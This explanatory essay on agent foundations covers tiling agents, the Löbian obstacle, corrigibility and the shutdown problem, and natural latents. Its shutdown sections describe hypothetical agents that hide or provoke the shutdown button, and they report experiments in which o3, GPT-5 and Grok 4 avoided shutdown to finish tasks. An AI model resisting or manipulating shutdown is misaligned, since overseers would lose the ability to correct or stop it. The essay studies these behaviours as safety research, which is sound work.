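*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) calls an agent *tiling* if it approves of building agents very similar to itself, with similar goals, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor. The most straightforward agent that relies on formal proof does not tile.

Suppose an agent reasons in a formal system T, which includes arithmetic, and takes an action only if T proves the action is safe. The agent is considering building a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same system.

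1. The agent needs a proof in T that whatever the successor does will be safe.
2. The agent has read the successor's program, so T proves "if the successor takes action b, then T proves that b is safe".
3. To conclude that b is in fact safe, T must also prove "if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe".
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only if it already proves that b is safe.

The agent can therefore use this argument only for actions it could prove safe itself. This limit is called the *Löbian obstacle*. The agent acts on T's proofs, yet it can't approve of a copy that does the same. If T could prove its own soundness for every statement, it would be inconsistent, because it would prove "if T proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" and therefore, by Löb's theorem, that 0 = 1.

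One way round the obstacle is for each successor to use a weaker system. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom that everything T₀ proves is true, and define T₂, T₃ and so on in the same way. An agent that uses T₁ can trust a successor that uses T₀, but that successor can't trust another agent that uses T₀. An agent that starts at T₁₀₀ can therefore have a chain of at most 100 successors, each using a weaker system than the one before.

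Some systems never run out of weaker systems to trust, but too much trust causes another problem, which Yudkowsky called the *procrastination paradox*. Suppose an agent has to switch on a light at some point, and each day it can do so or leave it to its successor. If it can prove that its successor will make sure the light goes on, it can conclude that waiting is safe. Each successor reasons the same way, so the light stays off forever.

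Another approach is to accept less than certainty. In 2013, Stuart Armstrong pointed out that Löb's theorem doesn't carry over to probabilistic reasoning. The probabilistic logic from MIRI's November 2012 workshop shows how a reasoner might describe its own beliefs without contradiction. If it gives a sentence a probability of 0.7, it can be certain that this probability is between 0.69 and 0.71, but it can't in general be certain of the exact value. No practical computer could run such a reasoner. Logical inductors are computable and have limited trust in their own future beliefs, but their guarantees apply only in the long run.

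### Trust without proof

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study agents that maximise expected utility instead of looking for proofs. They define one agent as trusting another if it would not prefer to modify the other, given the chance. They ask whether an agent that follows updateless decision theory trusts its own later self.

In the version of the theory that chooses a whole policy at once, the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. This follows almost immediately from fairness, the assumption that only the agent's behaviour affects the results, which Demski and colleagues share with Yudkowsky and Soares. For any policy in which the agent rewrites itself, there is another in which it behaves identically without the rewriting, so the two are equally good. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because one computation settles every later action, so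 the agent never has to trust anything it can't predict.

A more realistic version chooses one action at a time, for the situation the agent is in. Such an agent can fail to cooperate with itself. Suppose an experimenter asks it to press a green or a red button, erases its memory of the choice, and asks again. She pays 10 dollars if it presses green both times, 5 dollars if it presses red both times, and otherwise nothing. If the agent thinks its other self will press red with probability q, red is worth 5q and green is worth 10(1 − q). It presses red whenever q is above two thirds, although pressing green twice would pay more. An agent that fails in this way has a reason to change its own design, so any theorem about trust has to assume that the agent doesn't face such problems.

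In the main theorem, the agent knows that its later self will follow the same decision rule but not what that self will do, and it still has no strict preference for self-modification. The theorem allows only modifications that change the agent's response to a single observation and don't lead to further modifications. It also requires the agent to estimate the value of its later choice as accurately as if it knew the choice, which is like knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. Demski and colleagues admit that this requirement almost violates the Vingean principle, and they describe their theorems as sketches.

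Researchers hope to make the theory more realistic by using logical induction. One difficulty is that updateless agents act on their earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything.

### The shutdown problem

*Understanding Trust* also applies its definition to an AI that trusts humans. Such an AI doesn't want to interfere when people try to change it or turn it off, which is a central part of corrigibility.

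In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) require a corrigible agent to tolerate or help with attempts to correct it, and not to deceive or manipulate its programmers. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and any agents it builds should be corrigible too. Almost any goal gives an agent reasons to do the opposite, because it will usually achieve less of that goal if someone turns it off or gives it a different one.

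Soares and colleagues reject two simple remedies. One is to penalise deception, but that would give the agent a reason to look for ways to mislead people that the definition of deception doesn't cover. They compare the penalty to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. The other is to make the agent uncertain about what its makers want. Suppose its task is to maximise people's inner satisfaction, and it has to learn what satisfies them. If it concludes that drugs do, it will resist being turned off so that it can go on drugging people.

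The *shutdown problem* is a simple case of accepting correction. The agent acts, its programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The programmers have one utility function for normal operation, Uₙ, and another that rewards shutting down, Uₛ. The agent uses Uₛ if they press the button and Uₙ otherwise.

For example, suppose a warehouse robot's normal work is worth 10, and shutting down after someone presses the button is worth c. If the robot leaves the button alone, someone will press it with probability 0.5. The robot can hide the button, which lowers the probability to 0.1, or provoke people into pressing it, which raises the probability to 0.9. Either would distract the robot and reduce the value of its normal work to 9. The table gives the expected utility of each option.

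| Value of shutting down | Ignore the button | Hide the button | Provoke people |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| c = 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| c = 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

If c is 0, the robot hides the button. If c is 20, it provokes people into pressing the button, which could be worse, since doing something alarming is a good way to make them press it. The robot ignores the button only if c is between 7.75 and 10.25. If hiding the button or provoking people reduced the value of normal work by only 0.1, this range would shrink to between about 9.78 and 10.03.

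Even if the programmers found the right c, it wouldn't stay right. If a new contract raised the value of the robot's normal work to 30, a c of 10 would be far too low.

Armstrong's method of *utility indifference* adjusts the value automatically. If someone presses the button, the agent receives Uₛ plus a compensating payment f, which depends on its earlier action a:

f(a) = E[Uₙ | no press, a] − E[Uₛ | press, a]

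If the robot expects 10 from normal work and 2 from shutting down, it gets an extra reward of 8 when the button is pressed, so it expects 10 either way. If its normal work becomes worth 30, the extra reward rises to 28. The robot therefore won't give up anything to make a press more or less likely. It still shuts down when someone presses the button, because nothing it does after that changes the extra reward.

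### Why the agent neglects the button

Suppose the robot is writing software for some cranes. It can make the cranes stop when someone presses the shutdown button, but the extra work would lower its utility by 0.1. If it doesn't do that work, the cranes will keep moving after the robot shuts down, an outcome with a utility of −1,000 under Uₛ.

| | Normal work | Shutting down | Payment | Total after a press |
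|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cranes stop | 9.9 | 2 | 7.9 | 9.9 |
| Cranes keep moving | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | 10 |

The robot saves the 0.1, since it is compensated for the runaway cranes however bad they are. Soares and colleagues think this will be hard to fix, because the compensation that causes the problem also makes the agent indifferent to the button. They also don't know how many resources an agent should use to keep its button working. If this took priority over everything else, the agent might use up valuable resources checking the button again and again.

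Utility indifference can also give a robot a reason to have its button pressed after bad news. Suppose the robot gets 10 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5. The robot could also build a small arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. It values each plan by what it expects if the button isn't pressed, and with the arm in place, that happens only when the coin lands heads. The robot therefore values building the arm at 10. A robot that couldn't reach the button might plan to do something destructive after bad news, so that people would press it. Soares and colleagues think that a better account of counterfactuals might solve this problem.

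*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* emphasises that these results follow directly from expected utility maximisation and don't depend on any special feature of shutdown. This is one reason to look for agents that don't maximise expected utility in the usual way.

### Agents with gaps in their preferences

In 2024, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved three theorems that generalize the difficulty. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) restates the first, which covers agents that have transitive preferences, plan by working backwards from their later choices, and don't care for its own sake whether they have tampered with the shutdown button. Such an agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects without a press, and will try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects after one.

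Exact indifference would avoid both outcomes, but Thornley's second theorem shows that it is rare in agents with complete preferences. If an agent is indifferent between a short life and a long one, even the slightest improvement to the long life makes the agent prefer the long life. The third theorem shows that patient agents will give up more to manipulate the button.

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes giving up completeness. The agent would have preferences between possible lives of the same length but none between lives of different lengths, however good or bad they were. Thornley defines preferences by behaviour, so an agent that always chooses X over Y prefers X, and one that chooses between them at random has no preference. Trainers could produce this pattern of preferences by giving the agent a lower reward for repeatedly choosing lives of the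 same length, and by preventing it from remembering which lengths it chose before.

An agent that resisted shutdown at random would be of little use. But Thornley argues that a competent agent in the real world never has to choose between a life that is certain to be short and one that is certain to be long, because whatever it does, it gives each length some probability. He gives the example of an agent that cares only about making paperclips, which would make one fewer paperclip if it resisted shutdown but would be more likely to be shut down late.

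| | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (90%) | 3 paperclips (10%) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (10%) | 2 paperclips (90%) | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximiser resists shutdown because resisting gives it more paperclips on average. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each length of life, and finds that allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip in both cases. Resisting would only change the odds between the two lengths, and the agent has no preference between them. Thornley compares this to an ice cream shop where a wheel picks your flavour. If you have no preference between the flavours, you won't pay the seller to bias the wheel.

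The agent can still make long-term investments. Suppose it can earn its user one dollar now or, if it is still running later, three dollars then. Thornley's full decision rule adds up the utilities for the different lengths of time the agent might run, ignoring how likely each length is. Taking the dollar earns 1 whether or not the agent is shut down early, so it scores 1 + 1 = 2. Investing earns 0 if the agent is shut down early and 3 if it keeps running, so it scores 0 + 3 = 3, and the agent invests.

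### Objections to Thornley's proposal

A trader might try to exploit the gaps in the agent's preferences. Thornley replies that the agent can make a plan and stick to it, like the traveller who refuses any ticket worse than one he has given up. Engineers need only show that an agent can do this, even if philosophers may call it irrational.

The case is harder when surviving is evidence of the agent's power. Suppose the agent thinks that if it resists and survives, it must be powerful enough to make ten paperclips. Resisting is then better than allowing shutdown in the late case, and the argument from the table no longer applies. Thornley replies that surviving after very little resistance would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would put almost no effort into resisting. In his example, that effort raises its chance of a late shutdown only from 10% to 10.01%. This is reassuring,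 but it depends on how the agent interprets evidence, which the theorem doesn't constrain.

The agent might also build other agents that resist shutdown on its behalf. Thornley answers that the easiest way for it to make another capable agent is to copy itself, and the copy would have the same gaps in its preferences. To make an agent without those gaps, it would have to train a new one, which people could more easily notice. This is a practical reason to expect corrigible successors, but it doesn't give the agent a motive to build them.

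Thorstad's main objection to the proposal is that it makes agents less useful. He discusses experiments in which Cullen and colleagues trained agents in simple grid worlds to collect coins while choosing evenly between game lengths. In his example, a game lasts two moves, but pressing a button adds three more. An ordinary agent learns to press the button and collect more coins. An agent trained to choose evenly presses it only about half the time, even if the longer game would bring a thousand coins. This agent still gets the maximum usefulness score, because the measure compares its result only with the best possible result for each game length. Cullen and colleagues accept that this isn't usefulness in the everyday sense.

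Part of this drawback is unavoidable, since the proposal is meant to prevent agents from doing whatever they can to keep running. But people often want a machine to protect itself. A delivery robot of this kind would go to some trouble to avoid a lorry that might damage it, but not to avoid one that would certainly destroy it. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports further tests of the method, including on language models.

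### How likely is resistance?

Thorstad also doubts that the theorems give us much reason to fear a catastrophe. His dog drops something disgusting when told to, even though it would rather eat it. Likewise, an AI that prefers to keep running might no longer prefer this once someone asks it to stop. The request is evidence that something is wrong, and an AI that cares about human wishes would also mind disobeying. Thornley's theorem assumes that the agent doesn't care about tampering for its own sake, and Thorstad argues that this assumption is much less plausible once a human has made an explicit request.

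This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats the theorem as a forecast. It doesn't make the proposal unnecessary, because Thornley intends the proposal as a third line of defence, in case attempts to align the AI and to make it dislike resisting shutdown both fail. The drugs example from Soares and colleagues also shows that an AI may care about people and still ignore them when it thinks it knows better.

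Experiments on whether language models accept shutdown have had mixed results. Thorstad describes a test by Schlatter and colleagues in which 13 language models solved mathematics problems until a message warned that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that clearer instructions eliminated the behaviour in the three models they tested. So the models may have avoided shutdown in order to finish their task, and may have no general tendency to preserve themselves.

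A model may also refuse to stop because it doesn't know whether the request is genuine. *ShutdownMod* (2026) addresses this by inserting shutdown requests into recordings of agents at work and giving the agents a way to verify the sender's signature. Some of the agents that refused to stop said it was because the task took priority.

### Making correction the main goal

Other proposals try to make the agent want shutdown or correction. In *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), Goldstein and Robinson suggest giving an AI the final goal of shutting down. If it escaped human control, it would turn itself off instead of harming anyone. Like the robot when c is 20, it might manipulate people into shutting it down, but Goldstein and Robinson argue that this problem is not so serious.

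In 2024, Max Harms proposed making corrigibility an agent's only goal. Soares and colleagues' robot has to do a job as well as respect a button, and it neglects the cranes because making them stop would interfere with the job. An agent that cared only about keeping its makers able to correct it would have no competing goal, and would do useful work because they asked it to. Harms also hopes that a roughly corrigible agent would help its makers find its remaining faults. But the proposal requires a good definition of corrigibility, because an agent that maximised a slightly wrong version could have reasons to defend it, as it might with any other wrong goal.

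Aran Nayebi instead gives the agent several goals and ranks them. Deferring to humans, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth and avoiding large side effects take priority over the task. For example, if the task can earn at most 10 points and ignoring a shutdown request loses 11, the agent never gains by disobeying. Keeping the switch working is a goal in its own right, so the agent has a reason to make the cranes stop. Nayebi proves that the ranking still gives guarantees when the agent has learned each goal with small errors, including when it builds other agents.

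He also proves that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary agent will stay safe after someone has tampered with it, although a check over a fixed number of steps is possible. The guarantees also depend on whether the agent's measures of deference and honesty are good enough. If they leave loopholes, the toaster objection applies here too.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) studies a game in which a person sends a robot her preferences and an instruction on whether to shut down. The robot can stay on when told to shut down, or shut down when told to stay on. Non-Archimedean utilities let one kind of value outweigh any amount of another, so they can express a strict ranking like Nayebi's without relying on large numbers. The paper also requires preferences about the shutdown instruction and preferences about everything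 else to be independent of each other.

### Why an agent may need both properties

A tiling agent passes its mistakes on to its successors. If its makers gave it the wrong goal, each successor will have that goal and a reason to protect it. A corrigible agent that doesn't tile shuts down when someone presses the shutdown button, but it may have built successors that don't. An agent therefore has to pass on its corrigibility while still letting people change its other properties, and perhaps its corrigibility as well.

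Demski and colleagues' theorems don't yet describe such an agent. They show that an agent has no strict preference for modifying itself, but an agent that did equally well without a safeguard might still remove it. The theorems also assume fairness, so they don't cover a world where people's responses to how an agent thinks affect the results. Programmers respond in this way when they read an agent's code and correct what they find there, even if the agent hasn't yet done anything wrong.

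## Whether different minds form the same concepts

Programmers can correct a goal only if they understand the concepts that express it, and an agent may replace those concepts as it learns. Suppose engineers tell a system to make as much diamond as it can. The system models the world as indivisible atoms of about a hundred kinds, so the engineers define diamond as carbon atoms that are each bonded to four others. The system then discovers that atoms are made of protons, neutrons and electrons, and its new model has no entry for carbon. A chemist would look for nuclei with six protons, but the goal doesn't include that rule, and other rules also fit the goal. The system might count only nuclei that also have six neutrons, and so ignore about 1% of the world's carbon.

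An agent's *ontology* is the set of concepts it uses to describe the world. Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) gave the first formal statement of what happens when an agent replaces its ontology and its goal is no longer well defined. Defining the goal in terms of the agent's own inputs, as AIXI does with its reward, would avoid the problem, because the inputs stay the same when the ontology changes. De Blanc rejects this approach because people want changes in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes. The agent may also try to manipulate the signal.

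He proposes translating the goal instead, and tests the idea on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations. The agent can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five locations.

De Blanc looks for a map that gives each new location a probability of corresponding to each old one, together with a map in the other direction. If the agent translates its position into the old model, predicts the result of a move there and translates the result back, it should get nearly the same answer as it would by predicting directly in the new model. His program searches for the pair of maps with the smallest mismatch. The best result from ten runs was:

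| New location | Corresponding old location |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The value of a new location is the average value of the old locations it might correspond to, weighted by these probabilities. The right end is therefore worth 1 and every other location 0, as one would hope. If the goal had been to stand in location 2, the new location 2 would be worth 1 and the new location 3 about 0.5. The original goal does not settle whether these two values are right. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It applies only to models with a finite number of states, and the search would take too long for a large model.

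### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Translation would be easier if different ontologies tended to contain the same concepts. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, proposed that they do. According to his *natural abstraction hypothesis*, for most things, a short summary contains all the information that matters for predicting distant things, and many kinds of minds will learn approximately the same summaries. He also expects these summaries to be the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.

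A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but someone who wants to know how it will affect the other side of the room needs little more than its temperature and pressure, because collisions soon scramble everything else. Wentworth's *telephone theorem*, named after the party game, generalises this. When information passes through a long chain of steps, only the information that each step preserves almost perfectly survives.

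*Natural Abstractions*, by Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan, gives a formal proof of this theorem but criticises the programme's progress, methods and relevance to AI safety. Wentworth agreed that several of his claims lacked theoretical support. For example, he had assumed that the information preserved in this way would fit into a short summary, but he now thinks this may not be true in general.

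### Natural latents

A *latent variable* is something a model uses to explain observations without observing it directly, such as the temperature of a gas. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one mind's latent variable must have a counterpart in another's. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the world, such as two distant chunks of a gas. A latent variable Λ is a *natural latent* over them if it meets two conditions:

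- Mediation: for anyone who knows Λ, X₁ gives no further information about X₂, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: either part alone is enough to work out Λ, so H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0.

Here H(Λ | X₁) is the average uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains after seeing X₁. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes close to meeting both conditions. Any chunk that isn't too small gives nearly the same temperature, and once you know the temperature, you can learn almost nothing about the positions of the molecules in one chunk from those in another. The crystal structure of a diamond may be similar, since you can determine it from any fragment.

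In the main theorem, two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and each has a latent variable that meets the mediation condition. Alice's variable is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whatever his may be, if and only if hers also meets the redundancy condition.

The proof is short when the conditions hold exactly. Suppose Alice can work out her variable from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. Given any value of Bob's variable, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the answer Alice gets from X₁ is independent of the answer she gets from X₂. But the two answers are always equal, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it is constant. Each value of Bob's variable therefore determines the value of Alice's.

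Redundancy is also necessary. Bob could use X₁ as his latent variable, because it trivially meets the mediation condition. Alice's variable would then have to be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so hers must be a function of X₂ too.

If Bob's variable is also natural, each agent can translate the other's. The same reasoning applies to an old theory and a new one. If "diamond" was natural over parts of the world that the old physics predicted correctly, any new theory that explains how those parts are related contains enough information to recover the concept. But the theorem shows only that a translation exists. As Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge, the agents still have to find out which word refers to which variable. Many parts of the world also have no natural latent in common. An exact natural latent exists only if X₁ and X₂ are independent given some quantity that one can calculate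 from either of them.

### Two runs of coin flips

Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips it n times, then another n times. The two runs are independent given the bias, so the bias meets the mediation condition exactly, but it meets the redundancy condition only approximately. If 62% of 1,000 flips land heads, the bias is probably between 0.59 and 0.65. This range narrows in proportion to 1/√n, so with 100,000 flips it would be about 0.617 to 0.623.

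Wentworth and Lorell calculate the error for a cruder variable, which is whether most of the flips in the first run landed heads. A second run of 1,000 flips nearly always gives the same answer, unless the bias is close to one half, and it leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average. The theorem allows for errors like this. It guarantees that someone who knows the bias can work out the majority with at most twice as much uncertainty, about 0.12 bits. Repeating the calculation for other lengths gives approximately:

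| Flips in each run | Uncertainty left by the other run (bits) | Limit on the translation error (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.058 | 0.12 |
| 10,000 | 0.018 | 0.037 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0018 | 0.0037 |

The majority is easy to recover, but it fails the mediation condition because it leaves out the margin. If heads won the first run by 900 to 100, you would expect more heads in the second run than if they had won by 510 to 490.

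Rounding the bias would be a compromise. If we round it to the nearest tenth, 1,000 flips usually reveal the rounded value, but the runs are still related even when we know that value, because 560 heads in the first run makes 560 more likely than 640 in the second. If we round it to the nearest thousandth, the runs are almost independent given the rounded value, but neither run is long enough to reveal it.

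Longer runs don't remove this trade-off. A second run of the same length narrows the estimate of the bias by a factor of about √2, which adds half a bit of information however long the runs are. That half bit matters relatively less when runs are longer, since a run of 1,000 flips provides about 4.4 bits of information about the bias and a run of a million about 9.4.

### A 500-dollar question

Because of this trade-off, an approximate natural latent has two definitions. A *deterministic* natural latent is one whose value is nearly determined by either part of the world alone. With a *stochastic* one, someone who has seen one part may still be uncertain of the value, but would learn almost nothing more about it from the other part.

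A reader commenting on Wentworth and Lorell's *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) illustrated the two kinds of latent with a bathroom mirror that fogs up at about the same temperature at which you get goose pimples. Once you have looked at the mirror, checking your skin adds almost nothing to what you know about the temperature, though you still don't know it exactly. The temperature is therefore a stochastic natural latent. Whether it is above or below the threshold is a deterministic natural latent, because you can tell from either observation alone.

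In April 2025, Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell offered 500 dollars for a proof that a good stochastic latent always comes with a deterministic one that is nearly as good. We can state the question exactly by adding up the errors:

stochastic error = I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) + I(Λ; X₁ | X₂)

deterministic error = I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + H(Λ | X₁) + H(Λ | X₂)

where I(A; B | C) is the information, in bits, that A and B give about each other once C is known. The question is whether there is a fixed number K such that the best deterministic latent never has more than K times the error of the best stochastic one.

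Four months later, Wentworth and Lorell announced their own proof and closed the bounty. Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen write in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* that they had started a project to gain experience with proofs about natural latents and had planned to try for the bounty. They instead set out to understand the published proof and improve its bound. After about 20 hours, they found that one step was wrong, and with Lorell's help they showed that this step could increase the error without limit.

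They still thought the conjecture was true. In numerical searches where X₁ and X₂ could each take two or three values, the highest ratio they found between the two errors was about 1.82. They also came close to a proof for the simplest case, in which each variable has two equally likely values.

In August 2026, Lorell published a new proof, which he had produced with language models over about a month. It is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Someone else had already written a Lean version of the conjecture independently, and the proof covers that version too. This helps address a common worry about such proofs, that the models may have proved something slightly different from what people intended. Lorell's proof gave K a value of 1,771. Other people, also using language models, soon reduced this to 96, and one of them reported that K could not be below 1.948.

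The proof settles the question, but its practical value is still limited. If K is 1,771, a stochastic error of 0.001 bits guarantees only that the deterministic error is below 1.8 bits, though this bound falls to 0.1 bits if K is 96. Lorell didn't write the proof out in prose because he thought it too ugly to read, so for now it gives people little idea of why the conjecture is true. In 2025, Wentworth and Lorell expected nearly all their later work on natural latents to build on the result, but one of the people who extended the new proof doubts that it matters much to the wider programme. Still, people could work on the question without agreeing on what a concept is, which is why two people new to these proofs could find the mistake.

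### Do trained networks converge?

Whether real minds form the same concepts is a question for experiments. Wentworth and Lorell mention several signs that they do. Babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have worked out most of the possible meanings beforehand. Researchers have found structures inside neural networks that correspond to human concepts, and engineers can merge two networks into one that works. Some of this evidence is weak, because babies have the same kind of brain as the adults who teach them, and the networks that engineers merge usually began as copies of a single network.

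Huh and colleagues compared networks more directly in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). A neural network represents each picture or sentence as a list of numbers, so researchers can see which items it places close together. Huh and colleagues measured how often two networks gave an item the same nearest neighbours. Among 78 vision networks, those that could do more tasks were more similar to one another. The researchers then gave about a thousand pictures to vision networks and the captions to language models. The more capable language models matched the vision networks more closely, but the highest score was only about 0.16 out of 1. Chance would give about 0.01, so the two kinds of network have something in common, but most of the neighbours were different. The score also doesn't measure mediation or redundancy, so it can't show whether the shared structure consists of natural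 latents.

Ziyin and Chuang explain a 2025 proof of convergence for deep linear networks, a simple class of networks in which each layer computes only weighted sums. If two such networks learn by stochastic gradient descent, a standard training method, every layer of one ends up with the same representation as every layer of the other, apart from a rotation, even if the networks differ in size and learn from different data. Most of the solutions that fit the data equally well don't have this property, but the training method finds one that does. The result therefore supports convergence among networks trained in this way, but not among minds in general. Wentworth's hypothesis attributes convergence to the structure of the world, and a mind that developed differently might not share a similarity caused by the training method. The proof also suggests at least six ways convergence can break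 down.

A result about factor analysis is less encouraging. Psychologists use this method to explain people's scores on many tests by a few hidden factors, such as verbal ability, and it can also be seen as a simple neural network. In *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation*, Peeters (2026) examines the long-standing problem that the data don't determine the factors' values uniquely, even if researchers know how many factors there are and have settled the choice of rotation. This is consistent with the translation theorem. Test scores are independent given the factors, so the mediation condition holds, but no single test fully reveals a person's verbal ability, so the redundancy condition fails.

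### Where translation could fail

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* shows what can happen when they don't. A cable carries a million random bits. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, Bob is almost certain that it is unrelated noise, and each gives the other's theory a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰. Their predictions differ by only about 50 bits of Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure. But Alice's natural latent is the whole million-bit message, while Bob's is empty because he sees no connection between input and output to explain. Both latents meet the theorem's conditions to within about a billionth of a bit.

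Several readers replied that concepts ought to behave like this. Fifty bits is a lot of evidence, about as much as seeing a coin that might be two-headed land heads 50 times in a row, and a neuroscientist might rightly rethink her concepts after reading one decisive paper. Another reader suggested that a realistic agent would keep separate concepts for the two theories and assign a probability to each theory. One way of constructing the latents also partly repairs the problem by giving Alice and Bob variables whose implications for the message differ by only about 100 bits, although the general limit on the error grows with the number of variables. These replies are reassuring about two minds with similar evidence, but less so about an AI that has learned to accept a theory we consider almost impossible, since its concepts could then be very different from ours.

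Alice and Bob must also agree on how to divide the world into parts. If they divide a photograph of a bicycle into small patches, each patch shows the bicycle's colour but not its shape. If they separate it into red, green and blue images instead, each image shows the shape but not the colour. Which property is redundant therefore depends on how they divide the photograph. Even the temperature example requires parts that contain many molecules. *Abstractions are not Natural* is one of several essays that reject the hypothesis, and another argues that abstractions depend on the observer.

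Defenders answer that some latents are natural over much larger parts of the world than others, which gives different minds a reason to settle on the same ones. Some defenders also limit the hypothesis to systems with many parts that developed through local selection, as brains did through evolution and neural networks do through training. This version is more plausible, but it gives us no reason to expect the same concepts in a mind designed another way. It is also harder to test. One critic asked what would count as evidence against the hypothesis if examples of systems with different concepts don't count.

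Human values may be harder to translate than diamonds. An AI could predict the behaviour of planets and cells without any concept of fairness. It would probably need one to predict people, whose laws, arguments and everyday choices reflect what they think is fair. But people disagree about fairness, and the redundancy condition would select only what one could learn from each of them separately, which might be very little. Other things people value, such as health, may well be natural concepts, but translating them wouldn't tell an AI how to weigh one against another. An AI could also understand all of this perfectly and still have a goal stated in other terms.

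People also face ontological crises, for example when they stop believing in souls but still care about one another. De Blanc suggested studying how people reinterpret their values in such cases, because the answer might help in building a machine that serves those values.

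## How mathematics and philosophy are combined in the work

Many of the results described so far began as vague ideas that somebody turned into definitions. Wentworth, for example, started from the idea that different minds share concepts, and arrived at two conditions precise enough for other people to find a mistake in a proof about them. Researchers call this kind of work *deconfusion*, which means making a muddled concept clear enough to define it and prove things about it. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, Altair calls it the only principle that guides his choice of research.

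Altair starts by collecting examples. Some are puzzling, such as the ball rolling downhill, and others already have good explanations that any new theory has to preserve. A tempting definition often conflicts with intuition in one of these cases. For instance, "ends up in a small set of states" also covers the water in a capped bottle. Altair then changes the definition, tries to prove something with it and goes back to the examples, because a generalisation can drift away from the case that suggested it. He also explains his ideas to other people. If he can't eventually convince them, he takes this as a sign that he may still be confused, even if he doesn't feel confused. He uses proofs to understand how systems behave, not to make an AI that is provably safe.

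### Turing's definition of computation

Alan Turing's analysis of computation is the field's favourite example of success. In 1928, David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann posed the *Entscheidungsproblem* (German for "decision problem"), which asks for a mechanical procedure that decides whether any given statement in a standard logical language follows from the rules of logic alone. Anyone who found such a procedure could settle the question by writing it down, but proving that none exists requires first defining "mechanical procedure". People described it informally as a method that someone could follow without insight or ingenuity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* points out that this description isn't rigorous, because it doesn't explain what it means for a method to require no insight or ingenuity.

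In *On Computable Numbers*, Turing (1936) started with a person doing calculations in pencil on squared paper. She can use only finitely many symbols, because if there were infinitely many, some would look almost identical. She can look at only a few squares at once and be in only finitely many states of mind. At each step she reads a symbol, perhaps changes it, moves to a nearby square and enters a new state. Turing described an imaginary machine that does only these things, and called a number computable if such a machine can print its digits. He checked that familiar numbers such as π and e are computable.

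Turing answered an apparent counterexample to the definition. Every machine has a finite description, so we can list the machines that print endless 0s and 1s. We can then define a new sequence whose nth digit is the opposite of the nth machine's nth digit. It seems that anyone could work out this sequence step by step, yet no machine on the list prints it. But working it out would require finding out which machines go on printing digits forever, and Turing proved that no machine can do this in general. He used this argument in his proof that the Entscheidungsproblem has no solution.

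Turing acknowledged that any argument for his definition of computability must appeal to intuition, because no one can prove that a mathematical object matches an informal idea. He did outline a proof that his definition is equivalent to one that the American logician Alonzo Church had just published in very different terms. Kurt Gödel had found Church's definition unsatisfactory but accepted Turing's, even though the two pick out the same functions. Turing's philosophical account of what a person does when she calculates persuaded him.

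### Replacing a vague concept with an exact one

In 1950, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap described this kind of replacement in general terms and called it *explication*. He said the new concept should be similar enough to the old one to replace it in most uses. It should also be exact, fruitful (useful for stating many general laws), and as simple as the other requirements allow. His example was the word "fish", which once covered whales. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept because they could make more true generalizations about the animals it covered. Carnap thought that an explication can only be more or less satisfactory, not strictly right or wrong, because the old concept is too vague.

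A definition of "agent" may exclude some things that people call agents if it is useful enough to justify excluding them. A definition can also fail despite being exact and simple. For example, "anything that maximises some utility function" includes even rocks, so it supports no interesting laws about agents in particular.

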